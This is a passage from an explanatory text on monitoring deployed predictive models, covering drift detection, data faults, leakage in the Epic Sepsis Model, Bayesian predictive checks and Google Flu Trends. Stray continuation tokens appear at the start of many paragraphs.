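With an allowed false-alarm probability of 25 percent, the guesses shortened the delay modestly, by about 20 percent in the image test and 12 percent in the other test. Most of the remaining delay comes from the bounds and from averaging over the whole period since deployment. The method makes no assumptions about how the data shift, but the labeled cases must be a random sample of current cases. Cases that customers complained about, or that fraud investigators chose to examine, would bias the correction.

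### What unlabeled data cannot reveal

Why not do without labels and simply build a better input detector? Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, give a short mathematical reason. Let $r(x,y)$ be the frequency of a case in the new data divided by its frequency in the old, and let $\ell(x,y)$ be 1 if the model gets that case wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The loss of accuracy is

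$$\Delta_{\text{acc}}=\mathbb E_{\text{old}}\bigl[(r(x,y)-1)\,\ell(x,y)\bigr].$$

Cases that the model gets right add nothing to its error rate, however much their frequency changes. Accuracy falls only if the cases it gets wrong become, in total, a larger share of the data.

Suppose the streaming model is wrong about 20 percent of students, who make up a tenth of subscribers, and 2 percent of everyone else. Its overall error rate is 3.8 percent. If the students' share grows by 20 percentage points, the error rate rises to 7.4 percent. If instead 20 percent of subscribers move from the countryside to cities, and the model is wrong equally often in both places, the error rate stays at 3.8 percent. A detector that measures only how much the inputs have changed could react equally strongly to both shifts.

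The team could have calculated the 7.4 percent without any new labels, from the old error rates and the new share of students, but that calculation assumes that students still behave as they used to. If they have started cancelling for new reasons, the inputs look exactly the same but the error rate is different. No statistic computed from the inputs and the model's outputs can distinguish this change from unchanged behaviour.

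Nguyen and colleagues systematically swapped the labels in ten datasets while leaving the inputs alone. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine of the datasets, their input detector separated the altered data from normal data no better than when nothing had been changed. Covertype was the exception because their sampling had slightly disturbed its inputs too. When they changed only the label frequencies, which barely affected accuracy, the detector responded strongly on seven of the ten.

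The detector, CALD, monitors models that read a table of labeled examples and predict new rows without further training. It briefly retrains a copy of the model's last layers to answer a set of old, labeled cases correctly while contradicting the model's predictions on the new batch. When the new batch resembles the old cases, contradicting those predictions makes the copy do badly on the old cases. The copy can do both when the batch is different, so an unusually low loss on the old cases triggers the alarm.

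CALD alone often raised alarms over harmless changes, so the researchers added a second signal, the drop in the model's average confidence, and required both signals for an alarm. They tested the combination on 15 shifts, seven harmless and eight harmful.

| | Correct silence on benign shifts | Detection of harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD alone | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Confidence alone | 0.76 | 0.97 |
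| Both required | 0.83 | 0.77 |

Compared with CALD alone, the combination removes most false alarms with little downside. But the case for it is weaker when compared with confidence alone. Based on averages worked out from the published results for each dataset, also requiring CALD's agreement raises silence by 7 points but lowers detection by 20. A team that fears missed failures more than false alarms would do better with confidence alone, at least on these datasets.

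A model's confidence can also be misleading. On a bank's marketing data, the model became much less confident although its accuracy fell only slightly, and the combination still raised an alarm 77 percent of the time. The opposite case is more dangerous, because a model that is confidently wrong would suppress the alarm, and requiring both signals doesn't protect against that.

### Changed customers or broken data

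Input drift can also come from a local fault, and a team that mistakes the fault for a change in the world may retrain a model on corrupted data. Leest and colleagues illustrate this with a real dataset from a music-streaming service. Recorded listening may fall because subscribers have lost interest, in which case more of them will cancel. It may also fall because the software failed to match some users to their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros, which doesn't make those users any more likely to cancel.

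The researchers simulated both situations and estimated the model's performance without current labels. One method, importance weighting, assumes the customers have changed. If inactive users have become twice as common, it counts each inactive user in the old labeled data twice. Another, optimal transport, assumes only the records have changed, so it matches current records to old ones and keeps the old labels. The table gives the average error of each estimate of the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1 that balances missed cancellations against false warnings.

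| What really happened | Assume no change | Assume changed customers | Assume changed records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Under the wrong assumption, the estimate was worse than if the team had ignored the drift. When both changes occurred, each method did worse than assuming nothing had changed.

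Their own method uses records of how the software produced each value, such as a log of failed matches. It first reproduces the fault in old, labeled data, for instance by blanking the listening records of the same share of users. Then it reweights those data to match the current customers, using only columns that the fault did not touch. The deployed model's score on the reweighted data estimates its current performance. Repeating the test without the fault shows how much a repair would improve performance, which helps engineers decide what to fix first.

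In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating input drift from local faults generally improved both estimates. The main experiments assumed that engineers had already identified each fault, so they did not test the search for faults. The method also assumes that customers with similar values in the unaffected columns still behave as they did before, so it would miss concept drift.

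### What retraining presupposes

Retraining on recent data takes for granted that the same inputs still suffice and that the target is still the right one.

What looks like concept drift may really be a missing input. Suppose a rival service sends some subscribers a discount offer, $Z$, that the model has no record of. For subscribers with listening habits $X$,

$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_z P(Y\mid X,Z=z)\,P(Z=z\mid X).$$

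Suppose 5 percent of subscribers cancel without an offer and 25 percent cancel with one. As the share who have received the offer grows from a tenth to half, the overall cancellation rate rises from 7 to 15 percent. The relation between listening and cancelling has drifted, although people respond to the offer as before.

Retraining will move the model's prediction from 7 to 15 percent, which is correct on average. But no subscriber has a 15 percent risk, and the model's inputs still don't show which of them have the offer. When the rival ends its campaign, the prediction will be wrong again. A model with the offer among its inputs would not have needed retraining.

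A team can check for this by testing the retrained model on fresh cases. If its error rate returns to the level before the drift, the old design was probably adequate. If the error rate stays high despite plenty of new data, the inputs may no longer be enough, although the outcomes may also have become harder for anyone to predict. If the model repeatedly needs retraining because the same relation has changed, the team also has reason to look for a missing input.

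The error rate gives no such clue when the target is wrong, as user approval may have been for ChatGPT. DDM, ADWIN and the input detectors all compare the present with an earlier period that the team assumes was sound. A model that was wrong from its first day, such as one hospital sepsis alert, never had a sound period to compare against.

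## A hospital sepsis alert that was wrong from the start

Sepsis is the body's extreme reaction to an infection, and it makes organs fail. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the symptoms are vague and doctors miss many cases. More than half of American hospitals use medical-records software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a warning system called the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted.

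### What the model learned to predict

Every 15 or 20 minutes, the model turns a patient's electronic record into a score from 0 to 100. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. The model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input $x_j$ by a fixed weight $w_j$ and converts the total into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0+w_1x_1+\dots+w_mx_m)}}.$$

One of the model's inputs is whether the patient has received antibiotics. Epic developed the model using 405,000 patient encounters, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

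To set the weights, Epic needed to know which of those patients had sepsis and when it began. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher who tested the model, objected that it had therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it. If clinicians missed a case and the hospital never billed for it, that patient was labeled as not having sepsis in the training data.

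### The 2021 test at Michigan

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Singh and colleagues examined the model's scores for 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Their definition of sepsis required signs such as organ dysfunction, and they counted only scores from before a patient met that definition.

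They used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the scores separated the two groups of patients. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The Epic model got 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

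With the alert set at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18 percent of all stays but missed 67 percent of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Sepsis developed in 12 percent of the flagged stays and 5 percent of the others, so an alert was somewhat informative. But staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team but not for ordinary doctors and nurses, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it couldn't have improved the AUROC, which takes every possible threshold into account. EHRIntelligence reported on a later study in which higher thresholds missed too many cases and made late detection worse.

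Epic also pointed to 183 sepsis patients the model had flagged who had not received antibiotics in time. This is a better argument, because earlier treatment might have helped them. But to find them, staff would have had to check 6,971 flagged stays, or 38 for each of these patients.

Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. The model may well have predicted Epic's target as accurately as Epic reported. Results elsewhere were similar to Michigan's on average. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an AUROC of 0.65, with large differences between hospitals.

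### More alerts from fewer patients

The model's behavior changed visibly in the spring of 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts before and after each hospital system's first COVID-19 case.

| Week | Patients in the hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
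| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |

The number of patients fell by 35 percent, but alerts rose by 43 percent. Michigan turned the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

Hospitals had canceled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but cancellations alone can't explain the rise in alerts. If the hospitals had lost only patients who triggered no alerts, the original 953 daily alerts would have come from 14 percent of the remaining patients, not 21 percent. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from a change in who was in the hospital or how ill they were, probably because of COVID-19.

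Any of the earlier methods would have detected this. In a hospital with 400 patients and a normal alert rate of 9 percent, the upper control limit is about 13 percent. If the hospital's alert rate had followed the average, it would have crossed that limit two weeks after the first case.

The surge shows that the model's inputs drifted, but Wong and Cao's team did not measure its accuracy, so the surge doesn't show whether the model got worse. Other researchers found that it distinguished patients with sepsis from those without about equally well whether or not the patients had COVID-19. The nurses' complaint was still justified, since even accurate alerts burden a short-staffed hospital.

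### Scoring only the early predictions

A warning is useful mainly if it comes before doctors suspect sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested whether Epic's warnings did, using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician already suspected sepsis. In 85 percent of sepsis cases, that order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

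The researchers took the highest score from each stay and calculated the results three times, with successively earlier cutoffs.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the earliest cutoff, 5 percent of flagged patients had sepsis, the same share as among all patients, so a doctor could not use an alert at that stage to tell who was more likely to have sepsis. The model therefore failed a severe test of its use as an early warning, meaning a test that would very probably expose this flaw if it existed.

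Blood culture orders made the biggest difference. The AUROC was 0.53 for scores from before a culture order and 0.61 for those from before an order for fluids. Doctors often order a culture when they strongly suspect sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, said the team suspected that some inputs encode "clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis", perhaps unintentionally.

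Another possible explanation is that early prediction is harder. Patients' records contained a median of 22 orders at the first sign of suspicion and 79 when the patients met the criteria. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any doctors' orders. With the earlier cutoff, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, and the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the comparison model's drop of 0.09 measures how much harder the task became, difficulty accounts for more than half of the Epic model's drop of 0.15, and dependence on doctors' behavior accounts for the rest.

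The scoring method may also have lowered both figures. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, so they had little time to get a high score before the first order, while half of the patients without sepsis stayed for more than 86 hours. This could explain how a model can do slightly worse than a coin toss. But the Epic model still did worse than the comparison model under the same conditions.

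### Why the error rate need not change

Leakage is the use of information in training or testing that will not be available when people need the prediction. An invented hospital shows how well a model can appear to do because of it. Each month the hospital has 1,000 patients, and 50 develop sepsis. Doctors order blood cultures for 40 of those 50 and for 60 of the other 950. Suppose a model gives everyone a low score until a doctor orders a culture and then gives that patient a high one. It flags 80 percent of sepsis cases and 6.3 percent of the other patients, and its AUROC is

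$$\frac{1+0.80-0.063}{2}\approx0.87.$$

Before the orders, every patient has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. The model misses the same ten cases the doctors missed, and those were the cases that most needed a warning.

The next month, the model again makes 70 errors per 1,000 patients on the same mix of cases, so control charts and drift detectors show no change. The model would also pass a betting test with a tolerance of 10 percent.

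The flaw might become visible if doctors began to wait for the alert before ordering a culture. The model would then lose the input it relied on, and its error rate would rise. A team could easily mistake the increase for ordinary concept drift and retrain the model, but retraining with the same target and inputs would teach it to follow the doctors again.

The real Epic model used more than one input, and no one outside the company has published a version trained without the inputs that reflect doctors' decisions, so we don't know how much of its apparent skill came from them. But this was an assumption failure, because the model's accuracy in testing was assumed to carry over to the hours before doctors suspected sepsis, and at Michigan it did not.

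In response to the 2024 study, an Epic spokesperson pointed to hospitals that had benefited, telling Becker's Hospital Review for *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles* that published studies had found 44 percent lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner. The model could bring such benefits even if it only repeats a doctor's suspicion, because an alert may prompt a busy team to act on it. But Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that the 44 percent figure compares patients before and after the alert was introduced, with cases identified from billing codes. If staff became more aware of sepsis and recorded more mild cases, the death rate among recorded cases would fall even if no one's treatment improved.

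### Epic's second version

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, a few months before the first Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), the company changed its definition of sepsis to Sepsis-3, an international standard that did not exist when Epic developed the first model. The new version also replaces the logistic regression with a large set of decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' data. Because Epic changed all of this at once, one can't tell from better results which change was responsible.

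The new version has performed better than the old one. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Currey and Tarabichi of one emergency department, where the new version had an AUROC of 0.90 and the old one 0.77. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then compared the versions on 227,091 visits at four health systems. The new version's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old version's was between 0.65 and 0.84. When the researchers counted only the model's scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new version's AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

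At Michigan, the new version caught 60 percent of the sepsis cases in the study, compared with 33 percent in 2021. Of the patients it flagged, 13 percent had sepsis, about the same share as in 2021. The study left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood-count result, because the model's scores are unreliable at that point. These patients made up 30 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the new version caught about 42 percent.

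Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained copy on 198,494 hospital visits in and around Boston without showing doctors the scores. Its AUROC was 0.89, and it did not fall when they counted only scores from before orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. They concluded that the new version no longer had the old one's problem. But the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, probably because the model still depends somewhat on doctors' decisions or because sepsis is harder to predict early. In about two thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and few of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted to the hospital from the emergency department, the AUROC was also 0.75. The researchers looked for drift week by week and found none, but this is little evidence for or against leakage.

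Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, questioned the practice of judging each stay by its highest score. With one score per stay, a version of the model without local training had an AUROC of 0.86. When they tested every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. When they also silenced alerts for eight hours after each alarm, as many hospitals do, the average AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later correct ones.

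Other hourly or quarter-hourly tests gave the new version much higher figures, including 0.84 in Boston. Local training may explain part of the gap. Tuttle and colleagues also compared patients who had been in the hospital for the same length of time. Most of their sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival, so a model can score better on a test that pools all hours merely by giving new arrivals higher scores.

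The new target still depends on doctors' decisions. In these studies, a patient counts as having Sepsis-3 only if someone orders both a culture and antibiotics, so an untreated case counts as no sepsis. The recorded onset may also be late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. Researchers would need experts to review the records of untreated patients to find out whether the model detects sepsis that doctors miss. They could test whether it saves lives by showing the alerts for a random half of patients and comparing deaths between the two halves.

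### Two weeks of data

In August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original model. They could check whether it depended on doctors' orders by comparing each patient's scores before and after the first order.

This check needs few cases. With 50 sepsis patients and many more without sepsis, a useless model's AUROC typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.04 through chance. That is precise enough to distinguish it from a model with an AUROC of 0.76, the bottom of Epic's reported range. Michigan had about 140 sepsis cases a month, so it could have collected 50 in less than two weeks.

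## Bayesian model checks: could these data have come from this model?

The Michigan researchers exposed the sepsis model's weakness by comparing its scores before and after a doctor's first order, a test designed for one particular flaw. Statisticians also have a more general method, which is to simulate new data from a fitted model and compare the simulations with the real data. If the simulations almost never resemble the real data in some important respect, the model is missing something. The method comes from Bayesian statistics, where it makes up for a weakness in Bayes' rule.

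### Updating finds the best of the available answers

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, $p(\theta)$, which gives a probability to each setting $\theta$ of a model's parameters before any data arrive. Multiplying it by $p(y\mid\theta)$, the probability of the data $y$ under that setting, gives the posterior distribution:

$$p(\theta\mid y)\propto p(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta).$$

The posterior ranks a model's settings against one another, but it cannot show that all of them are wrong. Suppose a deployed model errs in 2 percent of decisions on weekdays and 9 percent at weekends, and its owners analyze the errors with a statistical model that assumes one constant rate. If every day brings the same number of decisions, the average rate is 4 percent. More data will make the owners more certain of that rate, even though it is wrong for every day of the week. After 10,000 decisions,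 the posterior puts the rate within about 0.4 percentage points of 4 percent, and after a million, within about 0.04.

Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, describe what happens in general. Let $q$ be the distribution that really generates the data. The distance of a setting $\theta$ from the truth is

$$d(\theta)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\,\mathbb E\left[\ln\frac{q(y_1,\dots,y_n)}{p(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid\theta)}\right],$$

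the average penalty per observation for using $\theta$ instead of the truth. After $n$ observations, the posterior is roughly proportional to

$$p(\theta)\,e^{-n\,(d(\theta)-d^*)},$$

where $d^*$ is the smallest distance that any setting achieves. In the example, a rate of 5 percent is further from the truth than 4 percent by about 0.0011 per decision, so 10,000 decisions favor 4 percent by about 78,000 to 1. Only differences between settings matter. If even the best setting is far from the truth, $d^*$ is large, but the formula subtracts it from every setting, so it leaves no trace in the posterior.

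The posterior may not even settle. Suppose the owners consider only two possible rates, 2 and 7 percent, and the true rate is 4.01 percent, where both fit the data equally well on average. After 10,000 decisions, the odds will more often than not favor one of the two rates by over a million to one. Which one is favored depends on chance, and with more data the odds can swing just as far the other way.

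### No likelihood for "none of the above"

We can't simply add a hypothesis that none of the listed models is right, because Bayes' rule requires the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and this one doesn't specify it.

The earlier calculation with eight errors in 100 cases avoided this difficulty by assuming that a failed model errs 6 percent of the time. A different assumption about the failed model's error rate would change the answer a great deal.

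| Error rate if the assumption has failed | Probability of failure after 8 errors in 100 |
|---|---|
| Exactly 6% | 59% |
| Anywhere from 0 to 20%, all equally likely | 40% |
| Anywhere from 0 to 100%, all equally likely | 12% |

A vaguer hypothesis spreads its probability over more possible results, so it assigns less to the one that happened. Even the last row covers only failures that show up as a constant error rate. Gelman and Shalizi add that a catch-all hypothesis would substantially change the other probabilities if someone could calculate its likelihood. They conclude that a statistician has to go beyond Bayes' rule and check the model directly against the data.

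### How a predictive check works

A fitted Bayesian model implies a distribution for new data of the same size and kind as the original. To get it, one averages the predictions of every setting, weighted by the posterior:

$$p(y^{\text{rep}}\mid y)=\int p(y^{\text{rep}}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid y)\,d\theta.$$

The analyst then chooses a statistic $T$, such as the largest value or the variance, and calculates the tail probability

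$$\Pr\bigl(T(y^{\text{rep}})\ge T(y)\mid y\bigr),$$

which is the share of simulated datasets in which $T$ is at least as large as in the real one. A value near 0 or 1 means that the model rarely produces data like these.

Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, trace the idea through three papers. In 1980, George Box simulated from the prior, before fitting the model, which mainly shows whether the prior and the data conflict. In 1984, Donald Rubin simulated from the posterior instead, as Irwin Guttman had proposed in 1967. In 1996, Andrew Gelman, Xiao-Li Meng and Hal Stern let the statistic depend on the parameters as well as the data, so an analyst can, for instance, measure how far each count is from the rate assumed to have produced it.

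Here are two invented records of a deployed model's errors over twelve weeks. Both contain 60 errors.

| Record | Errors in weeks 1 to 12 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 4, 7, 2, 5, 6, 3, 8, 5, 4, 9, 3, 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Clumped | 2, 1, 3, 2, 19, 21, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1 | 5 | 49.8 |

The simplest explanation is that errors occur independently at a constant rate. Weekly counts then follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its average. The posterior for the rate depends only on the total, so it is identical for the two records, and updating alone can't be used to distinguish them. With a prior that carries almost no information, the posterior is centered on 5 errors a week, with a standard deviation of about 0.65.

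A predictive check can, and it takes four steps:

1. Draw a rate from the posterior, for example 5.3.
2. Draw twelve weekly counts from a Poisson distribution with that rate.
3. Calculate the variance of the twelve counts.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and find the share of simulated variances that are at least as large as the real one.

The simulated variances nearly always lie between 1 and 13. For the record with spread-out errors, the tail probability is about one half, so its variance is ordinary. For the clumped record, even a million simulations would almost certainly produce no variance as large as 49.8. If the analyst had used the average as the statistic, both records would have passed with a tail probability of about one half, because the analyst had already fitted the model's rate to the average.

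The failed check shows that the rate was not constant or that the errors were not independent, but it doesn't show why. A two-week bug, a burst of unusual requests or one mistake copied to twenty customers would each produce this record. *Bayesian workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2020) includes programming errors in the statistical model among the reasons for a poor fit. A failed check is therefore consistent with a local fault, drift or an assumption failure.

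A graph often helps more than a tail probability, because it shows the direction of the misfit. Gelman and Shalizi describe a model of American voting in which higher income raised support for Republicans by the same amount in every state. When they plotted its predictions against survey responses, the lines did not fit. They let the effect of income vary by state and found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They specified this alternative only after the graph showed that the first model was wrong.

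The method works with any model that can generate data, Bayesian or not. For example, a lender could check whether borrowers default together by simulating a year of defaults thousands of times and comparing the largest number in any one town with the real figure.

### Using the same data twice

The usual check fits the model to a dataset and then tests whether the model can reproduce that same dataset. Li and Huggins (2022) explain in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* that, because this uses the same data twice, the resulting tail probabilities tend to stay away from 0 and 1, so false models pass too often.

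Moran and colleagues demonstrate this with a regression that has 100 coefficients and only 50 observations. When the prior allows large coefficients, the model fits the noise and estimates the coefficients badly. It still passes the ordinary predictive check because it reproduces the data it was fitted to.

Their remedy is to hold some data back. They fit the model to one part, $y^{\text{obs}}$, and compare its simulations with the other part, $y^{\text{new}}$:

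$$p_{\text{holdout}}=\Pr\bigl(T(y^{\text{rep}})\ge T(y^{\text{new}})\mid y^{\text{obs}},y^{\text{new}}\bigr).$$

This check rejects the overfitted regression. Moran and colleagues also prove that the tail probability is calibrated for a broad class of statistics, given enough data. A team that rejects models with a tail probability below 5 percent will then reject a correct model only 5 percent of the time.

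Suppose a third record has 20 errors in its first six weeks and 40 in its last six. A constant-rate model fitted to all twelve weeks will always pass a check on the average. If the model is fitted to the first six weeks alone, it predicts about 20 errors for the last six, give or take 6, and assigns a probability of about 0.5 percent to 40 or more.

Holding data back leaves less for fitting, and a single split can miss some flaws however large the dataset is. Li and Huggins give the example of a model that has the right average but assumes too much scatter around it. The average of the held-out data always falls well within the wide range the model predicts, so a check on the average almost never fails. They therefore propose a divided check, which repeats the test on several parts of the data and examines the tail probabilities together. If these are all near 0.5, the model predicts more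 variation than there is. They found that the single split works better for small datasets and large flaws, and the divided check for large datasets and subtle flaws.

Neither version suits data in which every observation depends on its neighbors, because the held-out part is then not really new. Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, faced this problem with seismic waves, which geologists use to map underground rock. Their method fits the model twice. The first fit is the ordinary posterior, which concentrates on the best single setting. The second is the mixture of settings that together predict the data best. With enough data, the two fits should agree if one setting is right, but the second usually stays spread out if the model is misspecified. For the clumped record of errors, the ordinary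 posterior centers on 5 a week, while the mixture would give weight to rates near 2 and rates near 20.

In the seismic case study, comparing the two fits by eye revealed when the researchers had given the model the wrong sensor locations. This is a local fault that someone can fix by correcting a file. The comparison can show that no single setting explains the data, but the reason may be mundane.

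### Who chooses the statistic

The result of a check depends on which statistic the analyst chooses. A careless analyst can pass a bad model by checking only the average, and a hostile one can keep trying statistics until a good model fails.

Gelman and Shalizi recommend looking for errors that would spoil the particular conclusion people want to draw from the model, and choosing a statistic that is sensitive to those errors. A team that uses the constant-rate model to decide how many people should be on call needs to know how bad the worst weeks get. At a rate of 5 errors a week, the worst of twelve weeks typically has about 9. The clumped record has a week with 21, so the largest weekly count is a better statistic for this team than the average. Passing a check is evidence against a flaw only if the model would probably have failed the check had the flaw been present.

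This advice still leaves the choice to people, who may prefer the answer they hoped for. Physicists often guard against this with blind analysis. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues describe how researchers hide the quantity they are measuring, or shift it by an unknown amount, until they have finished checking and correcting the model. That way, they can't stop looking for flaws as soon as they like the answer. A company could similarly have engineers settle the checks for a new version before they see how it affects revenue.

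### With enough data, every model fails

A more basic objection is that the outcome of a check is known in advance. Hardly any model is exactly true, so a check with enough data will reject it, even if its flaws are too small to matter in practice.

Gelman and Shalizi accept the premise, saying that in social science they have never seen a model that came close to being completely true, and they consider rejection for its own sake pointless. They check a model to learn how it fails and whether that failure affects the conclusions people draw from it. The size of the misfit therefore matters more than the tail probability. Heinrichs's monitor similarly ignored changes within a stated tolerance.

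The pattern of the misfit matters as well. Most statistical models treat whatever they can't explain as noise with no structure. Errors that grow with a customer's age or repeat every winter have a structure the model could have used, even if each error is small. In the voting model, income mattered less in richer states, and Gelman and Shalizi took this pattern in the differences between states as a further reason to change the model.

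This reply is convincing, but it implies that a check alone can't settle whether a model is acceptable. Somebody has to decide how much misfit is too much, and that depends on what the model is for.

### Can a model fail without a rival?

Some Bayesians think predictive checks are a mistake in principle. Gelman and Shalizi quote the statistician Mark Schervish, who wrote in 1995 that such tests "have no role to play in the Bayesian framework". On this view, the list of models should contain every model one is willing to consider, so rejecting the whole list would mean giving up on probability models altogether. Anyone willing to consider another model should add it to the list and update as usual.

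A low probability is not by itself evidence against a model. Any particular sequence of 100 coin tosses has a probability of less than one in $10^{30}$, but nobody concludes from a sequence that the coin is biased unless some other hypothesis makes that sequence much more probable. Tail probabilities can also overstate the case against a model. Suppose a model is supposed to err in exactly 4 percent of cases and makes 55 errors in 1,000. A sound model would make that many or more only about 1.2 percent of the time, which looks like evidence against the model. But it still has to be compared with a rival in which the error rate could be anything.

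| Rival hypothesis | The data favor |
|---|---|
| Any rate from 0 to 100%, all equally likely | The 4% model, by 4 to 1 |
| Any rate from 0 to 10%, all equally likely | The rival, by 2.5 to 1 |

With the first rival, data that looked damaging turn out to support the 4 percent model.

But the table also shows the weakness of relying on rivals. Both versions of the rival give the same estimate of the error rate, about 5.5 percent give or take 0.7. They differ only in whether they allow rates above 10 percent, which the data have already ruled out, yet this difference reverses the result. Gelman and Shalizi think this sensitivity has no solution, and they avoid calculating the probability that a model is true. When they have two plausible models, they prefer to build a larger one that contains both.

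Their main reply is that nobody can list every model that might be right, so it's impossible to follow the advice to add the missing ones. They also point out that by 1900 physicists knew of several results that Newtonian physics couldn't explain, including the orbit of Mercury. Physicists could tell that something had to change before anyone had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. Physicists today agree that general relativity and the standard model of particle physics can't both be completely right, although no accepted theory replaces them.

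The two sides are partly answering different questions. A team that sees a variance of 49.8 where its model predicts about 5 has good reason to investigate, even if it can't explain the difference. To decide what to use instead, the team needs a rival model and should compare the two on the same data. The coin example is also a weaker objection than it looks, because a predictive check uses a chosen statistic rather than the probability of the exact data. The analyst chose that statistic because some kinds of failure would make it large, so the check does draw on a vague idea of a rival.

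### Google Flu Trends

In November 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, a website that used Google searches to estimate how much flu there was in the United States. The official figures came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which collects reports from doctors on the share of visits that are for flu-like illness. These figures appeared one to two weeks late, while Google's estimates were about a day old.

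Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, a study by Google and CDC staff, describe how the model worked. Google counted how often people made each of the 50 million most common searches every week. A program chose the searches whose frequency best matched the CDC's figures over several years, and ended up with about 45. If $s$ is the share of all searches that are on this list and $v$ is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, the model was a straight line on the log-odds scale:

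$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v}=a+b\,\ln\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

Google held back one flu season when it fitted the model, and the estimates for that season matched the CDC's about as well as those for the other seasons did. But with 50 million candidates, some searches will follow the flu merely because they are also common in winter. Google's engineers had to remove several about high school basketball. The holdout check could not expose the ones they missed, because all the seasons, including the one held back, had ordinary winter flu.

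Cruz-Martinez and colleagues recommend splitting data along boundaries that matter to the theory instead of at random. Cosmologists, for example, fit their model to light from the early universe and use it to predict how fast the universe is expanding today. The prediction disagrees with direct measurements, and physicists are still debating why. Google's data included no pandemic to hold back for testing, but Google could have subtracted the average seasonal pattern from both the search and flu data and checked whether searches still followed the flu when a season came early or was unusually severe.

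### The missed wave of 2009

A new flu virus, H1N1 or "swine flu", reached the United States in the spring of 2009. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, found that Google's national estimates stayed below the level that indicates an epidemic from May to August. At the peak of this first wave, 2.7 percent of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, but Google estimated 1.5 percent. Over the whole wave, the model detected only about 3 percent of the illness above the normal seasonal level.

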